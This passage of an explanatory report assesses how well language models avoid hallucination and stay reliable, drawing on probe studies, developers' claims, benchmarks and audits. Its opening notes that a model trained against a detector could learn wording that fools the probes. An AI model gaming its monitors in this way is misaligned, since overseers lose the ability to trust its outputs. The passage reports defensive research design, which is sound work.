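A model trained against a detector may learn to fool it instead of becoming more accurate. To make this harder, the researchers ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the new model's text. The new model could therefore raise its reward only by changing what it wrote, not by altering its own activations. It could still learn wording that misleads the probes, and the researchers acknowledge that this might happen with longer training. Gemini also graded the final results, so consistent errors in its grading would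 affect both the training and the test, although the researchers checked samples by hand.

Gemma's activations contained information that was missing from its answers. Given 256 possible corrections for each false claim, probes that read those activations chose successful ones nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma did when it rated the corrections from 1 to 10.

### The commit-abstain circuit

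A model may answer a question even when its activations show that the question can't be answered. To understand why, Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of the model that determine whether it answers. Their study, published in September 2026, used ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some of the unanswerable questions had no known answer, some came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, and others had one of the necessary documents removed.

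The study measures the model's decision to answer or abstain just before it writes its first token, when every possible token has a score. The researchers take the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtract the highest score among those that begin an abstention, such as "I don't know". The difference, called the margin, is positive when the model leans towards answering. Its sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. On average, the margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUC of 0.81, but it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones.

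To locate the components responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each attention head, which moves information between tokens, and to each of the blocks that process a token's information between attention steps. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they applied pressure to open every gate and, separately, to close every gate. Gates on unimportant components moved with the pressure. The researchers classed components as promoting answers if their gates stayed open under pressure to close, and as promoting abstention if their gates stayed closed under pressure to open. These two groups made up about 5% of the components in a typical model. Those promoting answers tended to come in earlier layers, so the signal to abstain arrived late and was often too weak to reverse the decision.

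The researchers then altered the circuit. Amplifying the output of either group by up to three times had these average effects:

| | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered models | 32% | 30% |
| Answer-promoting components amplified | 21% | 42% |
| Abstention-promoting components amplified | 42% | 20% |

This kind of intervention, often called steering, made the models more or less likely to answer but no better at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions. Its effect is much like moving a threshold. Much stronger amplification of the answer-promoting components almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but even a thousandfold amplification of the other group didn't stop the models from answering unanswerable questions.

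Removing the components that promote abstention made the models answer more often, as expected. Removing those that promote answers also made the models answer more often, and it made the margin much worse at separating the two kinds of question. Nguyen and colleagues call this counterintuitive and infer that the answer-promoting components also carry information about whether a question can be answered.

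Reading the circuit worked better than altering it. The researchers trained a small network to predict from the circuit's activity whether a question was answerable, and had the model abstain when the prediction was below a threshold. This raised the share of correct decisions from 69% to 81%. A similar network that read randomly chosen components outside the circuit reached only 69%, so the choice of components mattered. A recent detector that reads the model's full activations reached about 79%, so the advantage over existing probes is fairly small. The network also beat the margin by an average of about seven percentage points on two question sets not used in training.

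Most of the gain came from fewer unnecessary abstentions, which fell from 32% to 13% of answerable questions. The reported averages suggest that answerable and unanswerable questions were equally common. If so, the models still answered about a quarter of the unanswerable ones.

The study does not cover wrong answers to answerable questions. A detector like this might therefore help the insurer when its search fails to find the flood clause, but there is no evidence yet that it would help when the model has the clause and misreads it.

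## Judging whether hallucination has fallen in released models

Switching to a newer model takes less work than retraining an old one or building a detector. Developers often announce that their latest model hallucinates less than the one before. Such a claim can be true and still tell the insurer little about its own customers' questions. Before relying on one, its testers should find out:

- Which questions the developer asked. Prompts that provoke errors, or that the developer collected because an older model failed on them, tend to show a larger improvement than everyday questions do.
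- Whether the models could search the web.
- How much reasoning each model did before answering.
- Which older model the developer chose for comparison, since an unusually weak one makes any successor look good.
- Who graded the answers, and whether people checked the grader.
- Whether the new model abstains more often or writes less.
- Whether the reduction is relative or absolute. A fall from 40% to 20% and a fall from 2% to 1% both halve the errors.

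### OpenAI's claim for GPT-6.1 Terra

In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper successor to GPT-5.6 Terra. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that the new model made fewer errors on OpenAI's internal set of error-inducing prompts. At low reasoning effort, the error rate fell from 53.6% to 16.7%. At maximum effort, it fell by 18 percentage points to 4.3%, which implies a rate of 22.3% for the older model.

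| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6.1 Terra | Fall in percentage points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 53.6% | 16.7% | 36.9 | 69% |
| Maximum | 22.3% | 4.3% | 18.0 | 81% |

OpenAI compared the models at matching effort, which is fair, but effort also makes a large difference. In the table, raising the older model from low to maximum effort cut its error rate by 58%. If the insurer already ran GPT-5.6 Terra at maximum effort and moved to GPT-6.1 Terra at low effort to save money, the error rate on these prompts would fall only from 22.3% to 16.7%, or by a quarter.

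Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. By the sample-size formula given earlier, about fifty prompts per model would be enough to detect either of them. It is harder to tell whether the improvement carries over to ordinary use. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.1 Terra* (2026), OpenAI stresses that the result is specific to this benchmark and may differ in everyday conversations. If 5% of the insurer's questions were as likely to cause errors as OpenAI's prompts, and both models got 1% of the others wrong, the overall error share at low effort would fall from about 3.6% to 1.8%, a reduction of about half instead of 69%.

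Neither Help Net Security nor InfoCity reports who graded the answers, whether the models could search, or how OpenAI counted abstentions. The treatment of abstentions could change what the result means. Suppose the older model never abstained, so that it got 46.4 prompts out of a hundred right at low effort. GPT-6.1 Terra, with 16.7 wrong, might have got the other 83.3 right. Or it might have got the same 46.4 right and abstained on 36.9, in which case the whole fall in errors would come from abstaining rather than from more correct answers. Help Net Security also reports that the new model is more likely to disclose its limitations honestly, so some of the fall may well come from abstention. That would still be an improvement, but if an employee had to answer those 36.9 questions at £5 each, they would cost the insurer about £185.

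### Comparing with an unusually weak model

A newer model can also hallucinate more. In 2025, OpenAI found that its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini hallucinated more than the earlier o1. PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's hallucination problem is getting worse according to OpenAI's own tests*, citing The New York Times, reports a hallucination rate of 33% for o3 on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. That was more than twice o1's rate. The rate alone doesn't show whether o3 could answer fewer questions correctly than o1 or attempted more of the questions on which it was uncertain.

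This reversal made o3 an easy model to improve on. OpenAI's charts for GPT-5, released later that year, include both o3 and GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason at length before answering. These are the shares of false claims in long answers without search, from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*:

| | GPT-4o | o3 | gpt-5-main | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact-Concepts | 0.9% | 5.9% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
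| LongFact-Objects | 1.1% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| FActScore | 5.6% | 24.2% | 6.9% | 3.7% |

On all three sets, gpt-5-thinking's share of false claims was more than 80% lower than o3's. Compared with GPT-4o's, its share was about a third lower on the FActScore biographies but slightly higher on the two LongFact sets. The faster gpt-5-main also did slightly worse than GPT-4o on two of the three sets. A customer who moved to GPT-5 from o3 would therefore have seen a large improvement, while one who moved from GPT-4o might have noticed none. Both comparisons are accurate, and a developer can choose which one to advertise.

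Turning search on can also change which model hallucinates less. Without search, o4-mini made more false claims than o3 in biographies (37.7% versus 24.2%). With search, it made slightly fewer (5.1% versus 5.7%), according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

An outside test at the time showed little change. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, measures how often models add unsupported statements when they summarise a document. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* gives Vectara's rates as 1.4% for GPT-5 and 1.49% for GPT-4o. Summarising a document is closer to the insurer's task than recalling biographies from memory is, and both models were already good at it.

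Outside tests need the same care when compared over time. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that GPT-5.4 had a hallucination rate of 7% on Vectara's leaderboard in July 2026. That is five times the rate for GPT-5, but it would be evidence of another reversal only if Vectara had used the same documents and grader both times.

### Percentages without a starting point

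Some reports of improvement give a relative reduction without the underlying error rates. GPT-5.5 Instant, which replaced GPT-5.3 Instant as ChatGPT's default model, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims in OpenAI's internal tests on high-risk prompts about medicine, law and finance, according to the news site TokenFeed. That would mean 105 fewer false claims per thousand if 20% of the older model's claims were false, but only about five fewer if 1% were.

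A reported drop in false claims can refer to the number per answer rather than the share of claims that are false, and a model can lower that number by writing less. Suppose the old model averages 30 claims per answer, of which 3 are false, and the new one averages 15, of which 1.425 are false. The number of false claims per answer has fallen by 52.5%, but the share of claims that are false has fallen only from 10% to 9.5%.

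OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Testing on real complaints is sensible, but it can exaggerate progress. For example, a model that gets each question wrong one time in ten, at random, will give about 100 wrong answers out of 1,000. If users flag those 100 and the developer puts the same questions to the same model again, it will get only about ten wrong, so an unchanged model appears to make 90% fewer errors. Having both the old and new models answer the flagged questions afresh avoids this problem. If OpenAI instead used the old model's original answers as the baseline, part of the 37.3% fall would come from how the questions were selected, not from a better model.

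Secondhand reports can add their own mistakes. Voss puts the hallucination rate of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 4.2% on AA-Omniscience, but in early November Artificial Analysis listed Carbon at 11% and a different model, Gemini 4 Argon, at 4%. The article probably confused the two. It also wrongly presents the figure as a rate on factual questions in general.

### Retesting 50 published findings

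A developer's announcement covers one release. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to the results by release date. They divided the fitted effect for September 2026 by the effect in the original paper, so 1 means the effect is as strong as first reported and 0 means it has gone. They call a finding "expired" if the result is 0.2 or less.

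| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | Inventing references, missing facts in the middle of long documents, abandoning a right answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | Inventing names of software packages, hallucinating in niche subjects, following malicious instructions hidden in text |
| Persists | 8 | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 | Favouring their own text when judging, praising what the user already likes, producing "random" numbers that are not evenly spread |

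In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and looked for every work it cited. They found that 55% of the citations were fake. Given the same prompts, recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented references, though Queen and Zou found that some models still make them up.

A finding can count as "expired" while some of the effect remains. If the effect is simply the share of fake citations, the finding would expire even with the trend line at 11%, a fifth of 55%. The effect can also remain strong in individual models. Results depend on the choice of questions too. On Fan and colleagues' questions about specialised research, about a third of the claims from two models without search had a wrong or missing source. Those models are older than the best ones in the retest, which may explain some of the gap.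 But in Queen and Zou's own results, hallucination in niche subjects has weakened but not expired, and a customer's policy is a very niche subject.

Widely cited failures should fade faster than errors in general, for two reasons. Developers read these papers and can train their models on the prompts that exposed the failures. Striking failures are also more likely to be published and cited than mild ones, so the original effects were probably larger than is typical, and almost any other set of models would show some decline. The share of findings that expired, 44%, is therefore a poor estimate of how much hallucination has fallen overall, though it is good evidence that the famous examples from 2023 no longer describe the best models.

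The retest has not been peer reviewed. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, notes that Queen and Zou published it directly online, and argues that months of review would probably have made the results stale. Such delays are a problem in this field. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) describes an AI therapy study that tested models such as GPT-3 and Claude 3 Haiku, many of which were outdated by the time readers saw the results. The insurer should check which models a critical study tested, and which older model a developer chose for a flattering comparison.

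### What tests of everyday questions find

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has begun to test chatbots on the kind of question the public asks. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put the same 22 questions to leading models every day for ten weeks and marked the answers by hand for factual accuracy, sourcing, timeliness, consistency and balance. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

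The models answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the core misinformation about the more sensitive subjects. But they sometimes presented outdated figures as current, and several stated rules that apply in only one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout the country. The insurer could see the same error if it sells different policies in Scotland and England.

Several of the errors have identifiable causes. TRT Haber names the five chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and reports that DeepSeek still gave Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. On 4 August, Gemini said that 12,210 migrants had arrived by small boat in the first half of 2026. It had subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the total of 14,526 up to and including 1 August, so its answer wrongly included the arrivals on 1 August.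 Both inputs and the subtraction were correct, so a checker that only compared each input with its source would have passed the answer.

Full Fact's test can't yet show whether hallucination has fallen, because there has been only one round. The charity plans more reports over the next year, which will show a trend if it keeps the questions and marking the same. As with AA-Omniscience, repeating the questions doesn't make up for having only 22 of them.

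In December 2024, 45 BBC journalists rated answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to 100 questions about the news. They found problems in 51% of the answers, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. A larger study in 2025 by the BBC and other members of the European Broadcasting Union found problems in about 45%. Sims, in *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong*, takes this as a sign that chatbots are improving. They may well be, but the second study covered more countries and languages, so the six-point difference could come from the questions or the raters. These figures also aren't hallucination rates, because the BBC's raters looked at attribution, impartiality and missing context too, and an answer can fail on any of those without containing a false statement.

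More recent tests also find frequent errors. Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates chatbots, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and that Grok's rate was nearly 52%. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, and outsiders would need to check that model's grading to confirm the result.

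The Open Data Institute, a British research body, tested chatbots with more than 22,000 prompts about public services such as tax and benefits. The chatbots gave many correct answers but rarely admitted not knowing something, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. The errors quoted in the article came from two small open models, and the ChatGPT version tested was GPT-4o, which was already old when the institute published its findings in February 2026.

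These results look far worse than OpenAI's, partly because they are error rates per answer, not per claim. If each answer about elections contained 20 claims and errors were independent, a factual error in 36% of answers would mean that about 2.2% of claims were false, which is within the range of OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.

### Why recorded cases can rise while the error rate falls

Counts of harm from hallucination have been rising fast. In May 2025, Marcus's *AI literacy, hallucinations, and the law* cited researcher Damien Charlotin's database of 112 court cases involving material invented by AI. Voss reports that a public tracker, probably the same one, had reached 1,598 cases by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, two lawyers had to pay more than $110,000 after filing briefs with 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations.

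A running total can't fall, so its growth alone proves little. But the tracker added about 1,400 cases in a year, against 200 in all the time before, so new cases were clearly arriving faster. This is compatible with better models, because the number of recorded cases is a product:

recorded cases = filings drafted with AI × share with an invented case × share that the lawyer fails to catch × share that someone notices and records

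With invented figures for two years, the calculation might go like this:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings drafted with AI | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Share with an invented case | 20% | 5% |
| Share of those that the lawyer fails to catch | 10% | 20% |
| Share of those that someone notices and records | 30% | 60% |
| Recorded cases | 60 | 600 |

In this example, the models' error rate falls by three-quarters, yet the tracker adds cases ten times as fast because use has grown, lawyers have become more trusting, and judges and opposing lawyers have learned what to look for. Nobody knows the real values. Marcus suspects that the tracker records only a tiny fraction of cases, since many judges probably don't notice invented citations or don't publicise them. If so, better detection alone could raise the count for years.

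The same problem affects any count of errors given without the total number of answers. In a separate trial, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims that it was about to debunk, and recorded 39 major errors in five months, including several models identifying an AI-generated photograph as real. But 39 errors in 200 answers would be a much higher error rate than 39 in 5,000.

Scientific papers provide better evidence, because researchers can search all of them in the same way. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues checked 97.1 million references in 2.47 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. They counted a reference as fabricated if they could not find its title in any of four large databases. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that the rate was about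 four fabricated references per 10,000 papers throughout 2023 and 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

Neither a growing number of papers nor more alert readers can explain the rise, because this is a rate and the method was the same for every year. The researchers suspect language models, but they don't rule out more activity by paper mills, which sell fake research, or changes in how databases index papers. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Mehr Fake-Quellen in Fachartikeln* describes a second study, which examined half a million articles and also found a rising share of suspected fakes, more than 1,100 in total.

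This is compatible with Queen and Zou's finding that new models rarely invent references, because Topaz's rate is per paper, not per reference that a model writes, so it rises when more authors use models. The rate also lags behind the release of new models. Papers usually take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so authors submitted most of the early 2026 papers between about June and November 2025, long before the release of GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5.

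Many authors also don't use the newest model. In UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, an account of Nature's report on the retest, Topaz says that fabricated references have probably increased because more people use language models, including older ones. A few users of older models can account for most of the invented references. Suppose 80% of AI-drafted papers come from a model that invents a reference in 1% of them, and 20% come from an older model that does so in 20%. Then 4.8% of all the papers will contain an invented reference, and five-sixths of those will come from the older model.

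Screening can raise or lower the count of invented references. Many publishers now use software to find them before publication, which should reduce the number in print even if models and authors stay the same. A more thorough search of papers already in print would raise the count. At the time of Topaz's audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, so uncorrected errors were still accumulating in the literature.

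The insurer could see the same pattern in its own service. If a new model cuts the share of wrong answers from 2% to 1%, but customers like it enough to ask 30,000 questions a month instead of 10,000, the number of wrong answers rises from 200 to 300 a month. The rate is the right figure for choosing between the models, but complaints staff need to plan for the number of wrong answers.

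## Testing whether a system succeeds every time

A model that gets only 1% of its answers wrong can still be unreliable. The error rate is an average over many questions, so it doesn't show whether two customers who ask the same thing will get the same answer. It also leaves out failures that involve no false statement. If the insurer's model gives the 28-day deadline on Monday but responds on Tuesday that it can't find one, it hasn't hallucinated, but customers can't depend on it. The testers have to ask each question several times and in several ways to detect this.

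### Pass@k and pass^k

Capability is what a system can do at its best, while reliability includes how consistently it succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for testing agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks such as changing a booking. Pass@k suits programming, where automatic tests can identify an attempt that works. An insurance customer usually sees only one attempt, so pass^k is more relevant to customer service.

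Suppose two systems each get 90% of their answers right. System A always answers the same nine questions out of ten correctly and always gets the tenth wrong. System B has a 90% chance of success on every question, independently each time.

| | One attempt | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| System B | 90% | 99.9% | 72.9% |

Testers can estimate both measures from a larger number of attempts. If a system succeeds on c of n attempts at a question, then

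pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With five successes in six attempts, 10 of the 20 possible sets of three contain only successes, so pass^3 is 50%. Every set of three contains at least one success, so pass@3 is 100%. The testers calculate these values for each question and then average them. They can't work them out from overall accuracy, which is the same for systems A and B.

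### Running the test

The insurer's testers could take 100 questions from the customer log and write three variants of each. A variant changes the wording, the order of the details or the customer's name, but not the correct answer. "My cellar flooded last week. Will you pay for the damage?" might become "Water got into my basement last week. Am I covered?" A second person should check every variant, because the policy might define a cellar and a basement differently.

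Each attempt should start in a new conversation, so that the model can't copy its earlier answer, and use the same settings that customers get. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists rounding differences in the computation and server load among the remaining causes of variation. The Princeton researchers also vary the tools an agent uses by changing date formats and field names, and by making tools fail at random with a probability of 20%. The insurer could do the same with its customer database.

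Testers have to decide beforehand whether an abstention counts as a failure. It should if the policy contains the answer, but not if the right response is to pass the question to an employee.

Testing four versions of each of 100 questions, with four attempts per version, produces 1,600 answers. These cover only 100 separate customer problems, so the repeats cannot replace a larger sample. A few attempts will also miss many occasional faults. If a question fails one time in ten, four attempts have only a 34% chance of revealing the fault, and 22 attempts are needed to raise that to 90%.

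### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a test of this kind with very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes its 544 text and image prompts, which cover 20 basic skills. In one, the system must count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

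The prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total. The models could not use web search or code.

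The researchers chose questions that would make a failure look absurd. They began with examples of elementary mistakes that people had shared on social media, then wrote similar questions. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The scores therefore don't estimate how often models fail on ordinary easy questions.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on single attempts, but on average they got all 16 answers right for only 85.8% of families. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single attempts and all 16 answers right for 92.4% of families. The share of families with all 16 answers right was 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, and 18.6% for the weakest model.

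These family scores are probably estimates rather than simple counts, because Faisal reports that the researchers sampled each prompt six times. By the formula above, a single failure in six attempts cuts a prompt's pass^4 from 100% to 33%, so the score is very sensitive to occasional mistakes, including grading mistakes.

The paper also reports a "Family Reliability Gap", the difference between the share of families a model solves at least once and the share it solves every time. It ranges from 7.6 percentage points for Astra to 80.1 for the weakest model. The top five all solved 100% of families at least once, so their gaps seem to come at least partly from applying skills inconsistently. The gaps could also include tasks that a model can't do at all if one correct answer out of 16 is enough to count as solving a family, because a model could then reach 100% while getting one of the four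 prompts wrong every time.

The exam also doesn't show that people are more reliable than the best models. At least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, but Faisal reports that they averaged 90.8% accuracy on a single attempt, lower than the top five models. People might do better on a second look, or they might make different mistakes each time.

### Why failures cluster, and how to repair them

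If 16 attempts were independent and each had a 97% chance of success, all of them would succeed with probability

0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61

The top five models averaged 85.8%, well above 61%, so their failures must cluster on particular prompts or families.

Astra's errors are strongly clustered. At an error rate of 2.2%, a set of 16 answers contains 0.35 wrong answers on average. Only 7.6% of sets contain any, so those sets must average about 4.6 wrong answers each (0.35/0.076). If errors were independent, about 30% of sets would contain at least one, and those sets would average only 1.2. One prompt that fails on all four attempts would explain most of the 4.6, though several prompts that fail some of the time could give the same average.

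Failures are easier to find and fix when they cluster. If most of the insurer's failures come from a few kinds of question, its testers can look for what the failing questions have in common and correct the cause. In Humanity's First Exam, visual perception accounts for 73% of wrong answers. Faisal reports that 31% of wrong answers involved positions, directions or paths in an image, and another 23% involved counting objects. An insurer whose customers send photographs could ask them to type the number of damaged windows instead of having the model count them.

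Asking again also helps less when errors cluster. Taking the majority answer from three attempts would raise system B's accuracy from 90% to 97.2%, but would leave system A's at 90%, because A gives the same wrong answer each time. Semantic entropy and other checks that compare samples miss A's errors for the same reason. Extra reasoning may not help either. Kelly and colleagues found that it brought far smaller gains on visual tasks than on text and symbolic ones.

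The testers therefore need to check the results for each wording of a question. If every wording fails every time, the model may lack a skill or have the wrong document. If one wording fails and the other three succeed, the information is available and the problem is probably how the system interprets the question, so rewriting the query might be enough. If every wording fails occasionally, a majority vote among several answers could help, or the system could pass the question to an employee when its answers disagree.

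After a repair, testers should try new variants as well as the old ones, since a change to the prompt may fix the failure only for the exact wording they tested. Google DeepMind keeps 432 of its 544 prompts private, so developers can't train on them.

### ShellBench and everyday tasks

Agents have more ways to fail than models that answer a single question, because they have to find files, use tools and finish the work. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 everyday tasks based on more than 10 million real requests to personal assistants. Each task comes with a set of files, typically 188, some of which are outdated or contain phishing emails. The researchers ran 12 models in up to five harnesses, the software through which a model reads files and acts. They gave each combination three attempts per task at each of three levels of reasoning effort.

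In the table, the last row shows what Astra's results would be if it had the same chance of success on every task and its attempts were independent:

| | One attempt | At least one success in three | Three successes in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 75.1% | 48.8% |
| Average of 59 combinations of model and harness | 44.4% | 61.2% | 28.2% |
| Astra with equal chances on every task | 62.5% | 94.7% | 24.4% |

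Astra's failures were also concentrated in certain cases. It succeeded on all three attempts in 48.8% of cases, on none in 24.9%, and on one or two in the other 26.3%. Retrying can help only with this last group, and only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded.

An overall score hides this variation. Koc and colleagues found that the standard deviation between the pass rates of the three attempts was typically only two percentage points, yet the average combination had mixed results in 33% of cases. A task that failed on one attempt and succeeded on the next could offset one that did the opposite. The insurer's testers should therefore keep the results for each question, even if the total barely changes between runs.

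Agents often fail ShellBench tasks for reasons other than hallucination. In one task, the agent had to find a restaurant that all of a user's guests could reach, afford and eat at, and name the files that supported its choice. Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, or 98%, but passed only 152. In 331 attempts, the only fault was not naming the required files. In another task, an agent could use a private calendar entry to choose a clinic appointment, but failed if it disclosed the entry in its reply. Overall, 9.9% of the attempts that met every correctness criterion still broke a safety requirement.

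An answer must meet every criterion to pass ShellBench, so omitting a file name counts as much as recommending a closed restaurant. That is reasonable if the user asked for the sources and needs them, but the insurer should also report serious failures separately. Koc and colleagues graded safety separately from correctness, though some of their safety criteria partly measure completeness.

Some of the inconsistency comes from the grader. GPT-6.1 Sol graded 90 of the 100 tasks, and when the researchers had it regrade 40 unchanged submissions, six received both a pass and a fail. People who checked a sample of its judgements on individual criteria agreed with 186 of 198 passes but only 64 of 80 fails. Wrongly failing good work lowers pass^k more than it lowers accuracy. If a grader wrongly fails 5% of perfect submissions, a perfect system would score 95% on single attempts but only about 86%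 on three in a row. The testers should have people regrade the questions with mixed results before trying to fix the system.

The same model can also perform differently when the software around it, called the harness, changes. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 64.7% of attempts in Hermes and 53.2% in Claude Code. An insurer that changes its harness therefore needs to repeat the test.

Repeated testing can be inexpensive. Based on Koc and colleagues' estimates of token costs, three attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $57 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $330 with GPT-6 Astra, excluding grading.

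Long tasks need much higher reliability at each step than short ones. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of completing each step correctly and can't recover from a mistake. It would complete a 69-step task about half the time and a 22-step task about 80% of the time. For any constant chance of failure per step, the task length at 50% success is about three times the length at 80%. If a developer reports only the longer figure, the agent will fail about half the time on tasks of that length.

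A system needs to be more reliable when people don't check its work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures may be good enough for an assistant whose work people review, but not for an agent that acts alone. The insurer could first use such an agent to draft letters for employees to review, and later let it reject claims.

### Whether reliability has risen more slowly than capability

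Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times and also used GPT-4o to write five paraphrases of each instruction. Their overall reliability score averages three things:

- consistency, which covers results, the actions taken and the resources used;
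- robustness, meaning how much of its accuracy an agent keeps when the wording, data formats or tools change;
- predictability, meaning how well its stated confidence matches its success.

They report safety separately, because an average could hide rare but severe harm.

Over 24 months of releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke fewer safety rules. But models still often succeeded on one run of a task and failed on another. On GAIA, their confidence did not distinguish successes from failures noticeably better than before, and in some of the newest models it did so less well. Most models handled tool failures well, but many remained sensitive to simple changes in wording.

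Part of the slow rise may come from how the study defines reliability. If p is the share of runs that succeed on a task, its measure of consistent results is

consistency = (2p − 1)²

averaged over all tasks. This treats an agent that always fails as perfectly consistent. For an agent with the same chance of success on every task, the measure compares with pass^3 as follows:

| Chance of success on each task | Consistency | Pass^3 |
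|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 72.9% |

An agent whose success rate rose from 10% to 90% would score no higher on consistency, although it would be far more likely to succeed three times in a row. The researchers chose such measures to separate reliability from capability. Some robustness scores were already close to their maximum, which also left little room for the overall score to rise.

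Pass^k has the opposite problem, because it depends heavily on accuracy. If an agent has the same chance p of success on every task in a test, pass^3 is p³, which rises more slowly than p when p is below about 58% and faster when it is above. As tests get easier, pass^3 could therefore seem to fall behind accuracy and then catch up, even if the agent hasn't changed.

The Princeton study is good evidence that, up to mid-2026, models' accuracy on these tasks improved faster than their consistency. It doesn't show that a user's chance of several successes in a row has stopped rising. It also covered only two sets of tasks, with one harness for each, and didn't test any GPT-6 models.

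More recent results are somewhat more encouraging, but inconclusive. According to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, leading models have made "significant progress" on the exam over the last six months. But the original questions are ones that models failed in May and June 2026, so newer models would probably do better on them even without being more reliable in general.

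GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate model in ShellBench, also lost proportionally less than average when every attempt had to succeed. Its rate of three successes in three attempts was 78% of its single-attempt rate, compared with 64% for the average combination. ShellBench compares models at a single time, so to find out whether this ratio improves from one release to the next, Koc and colleagues would have to give later models the same tasks, with the same harnesses and grader.

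## Finding out how effort is divided between reliability and capability

In the Princeton study, accuracy rose faster than consistency, but consistency may be harder to improve, so the difference doesn't show that developers put less effort into it. Effort means money, computing power and staff time. Outsiders see little of how a company divides these, so they rely on indirect evidence such as papers, published test results and spending totals.

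Some work counts as both reliability and capability work, wherever the line between them is drawn. If the insurer improves its search so that the model finds the flood clause more often, the model will answer more questions and make fewer errors.

### Counting papers

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, started with 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "robustness" and "evaluation". A language model then checked whether each match was about safety or reliability, which left 1,178 papers. The model also sorted these into eight categories, such as alignment, privacy, and testing and evaluation.

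Safety and reliability made up 12% of the universities' papers and 16% of the companies', after an adjustment for authors from other institutions. The totals in the paper's appendix are different and give about 14% and 20%.

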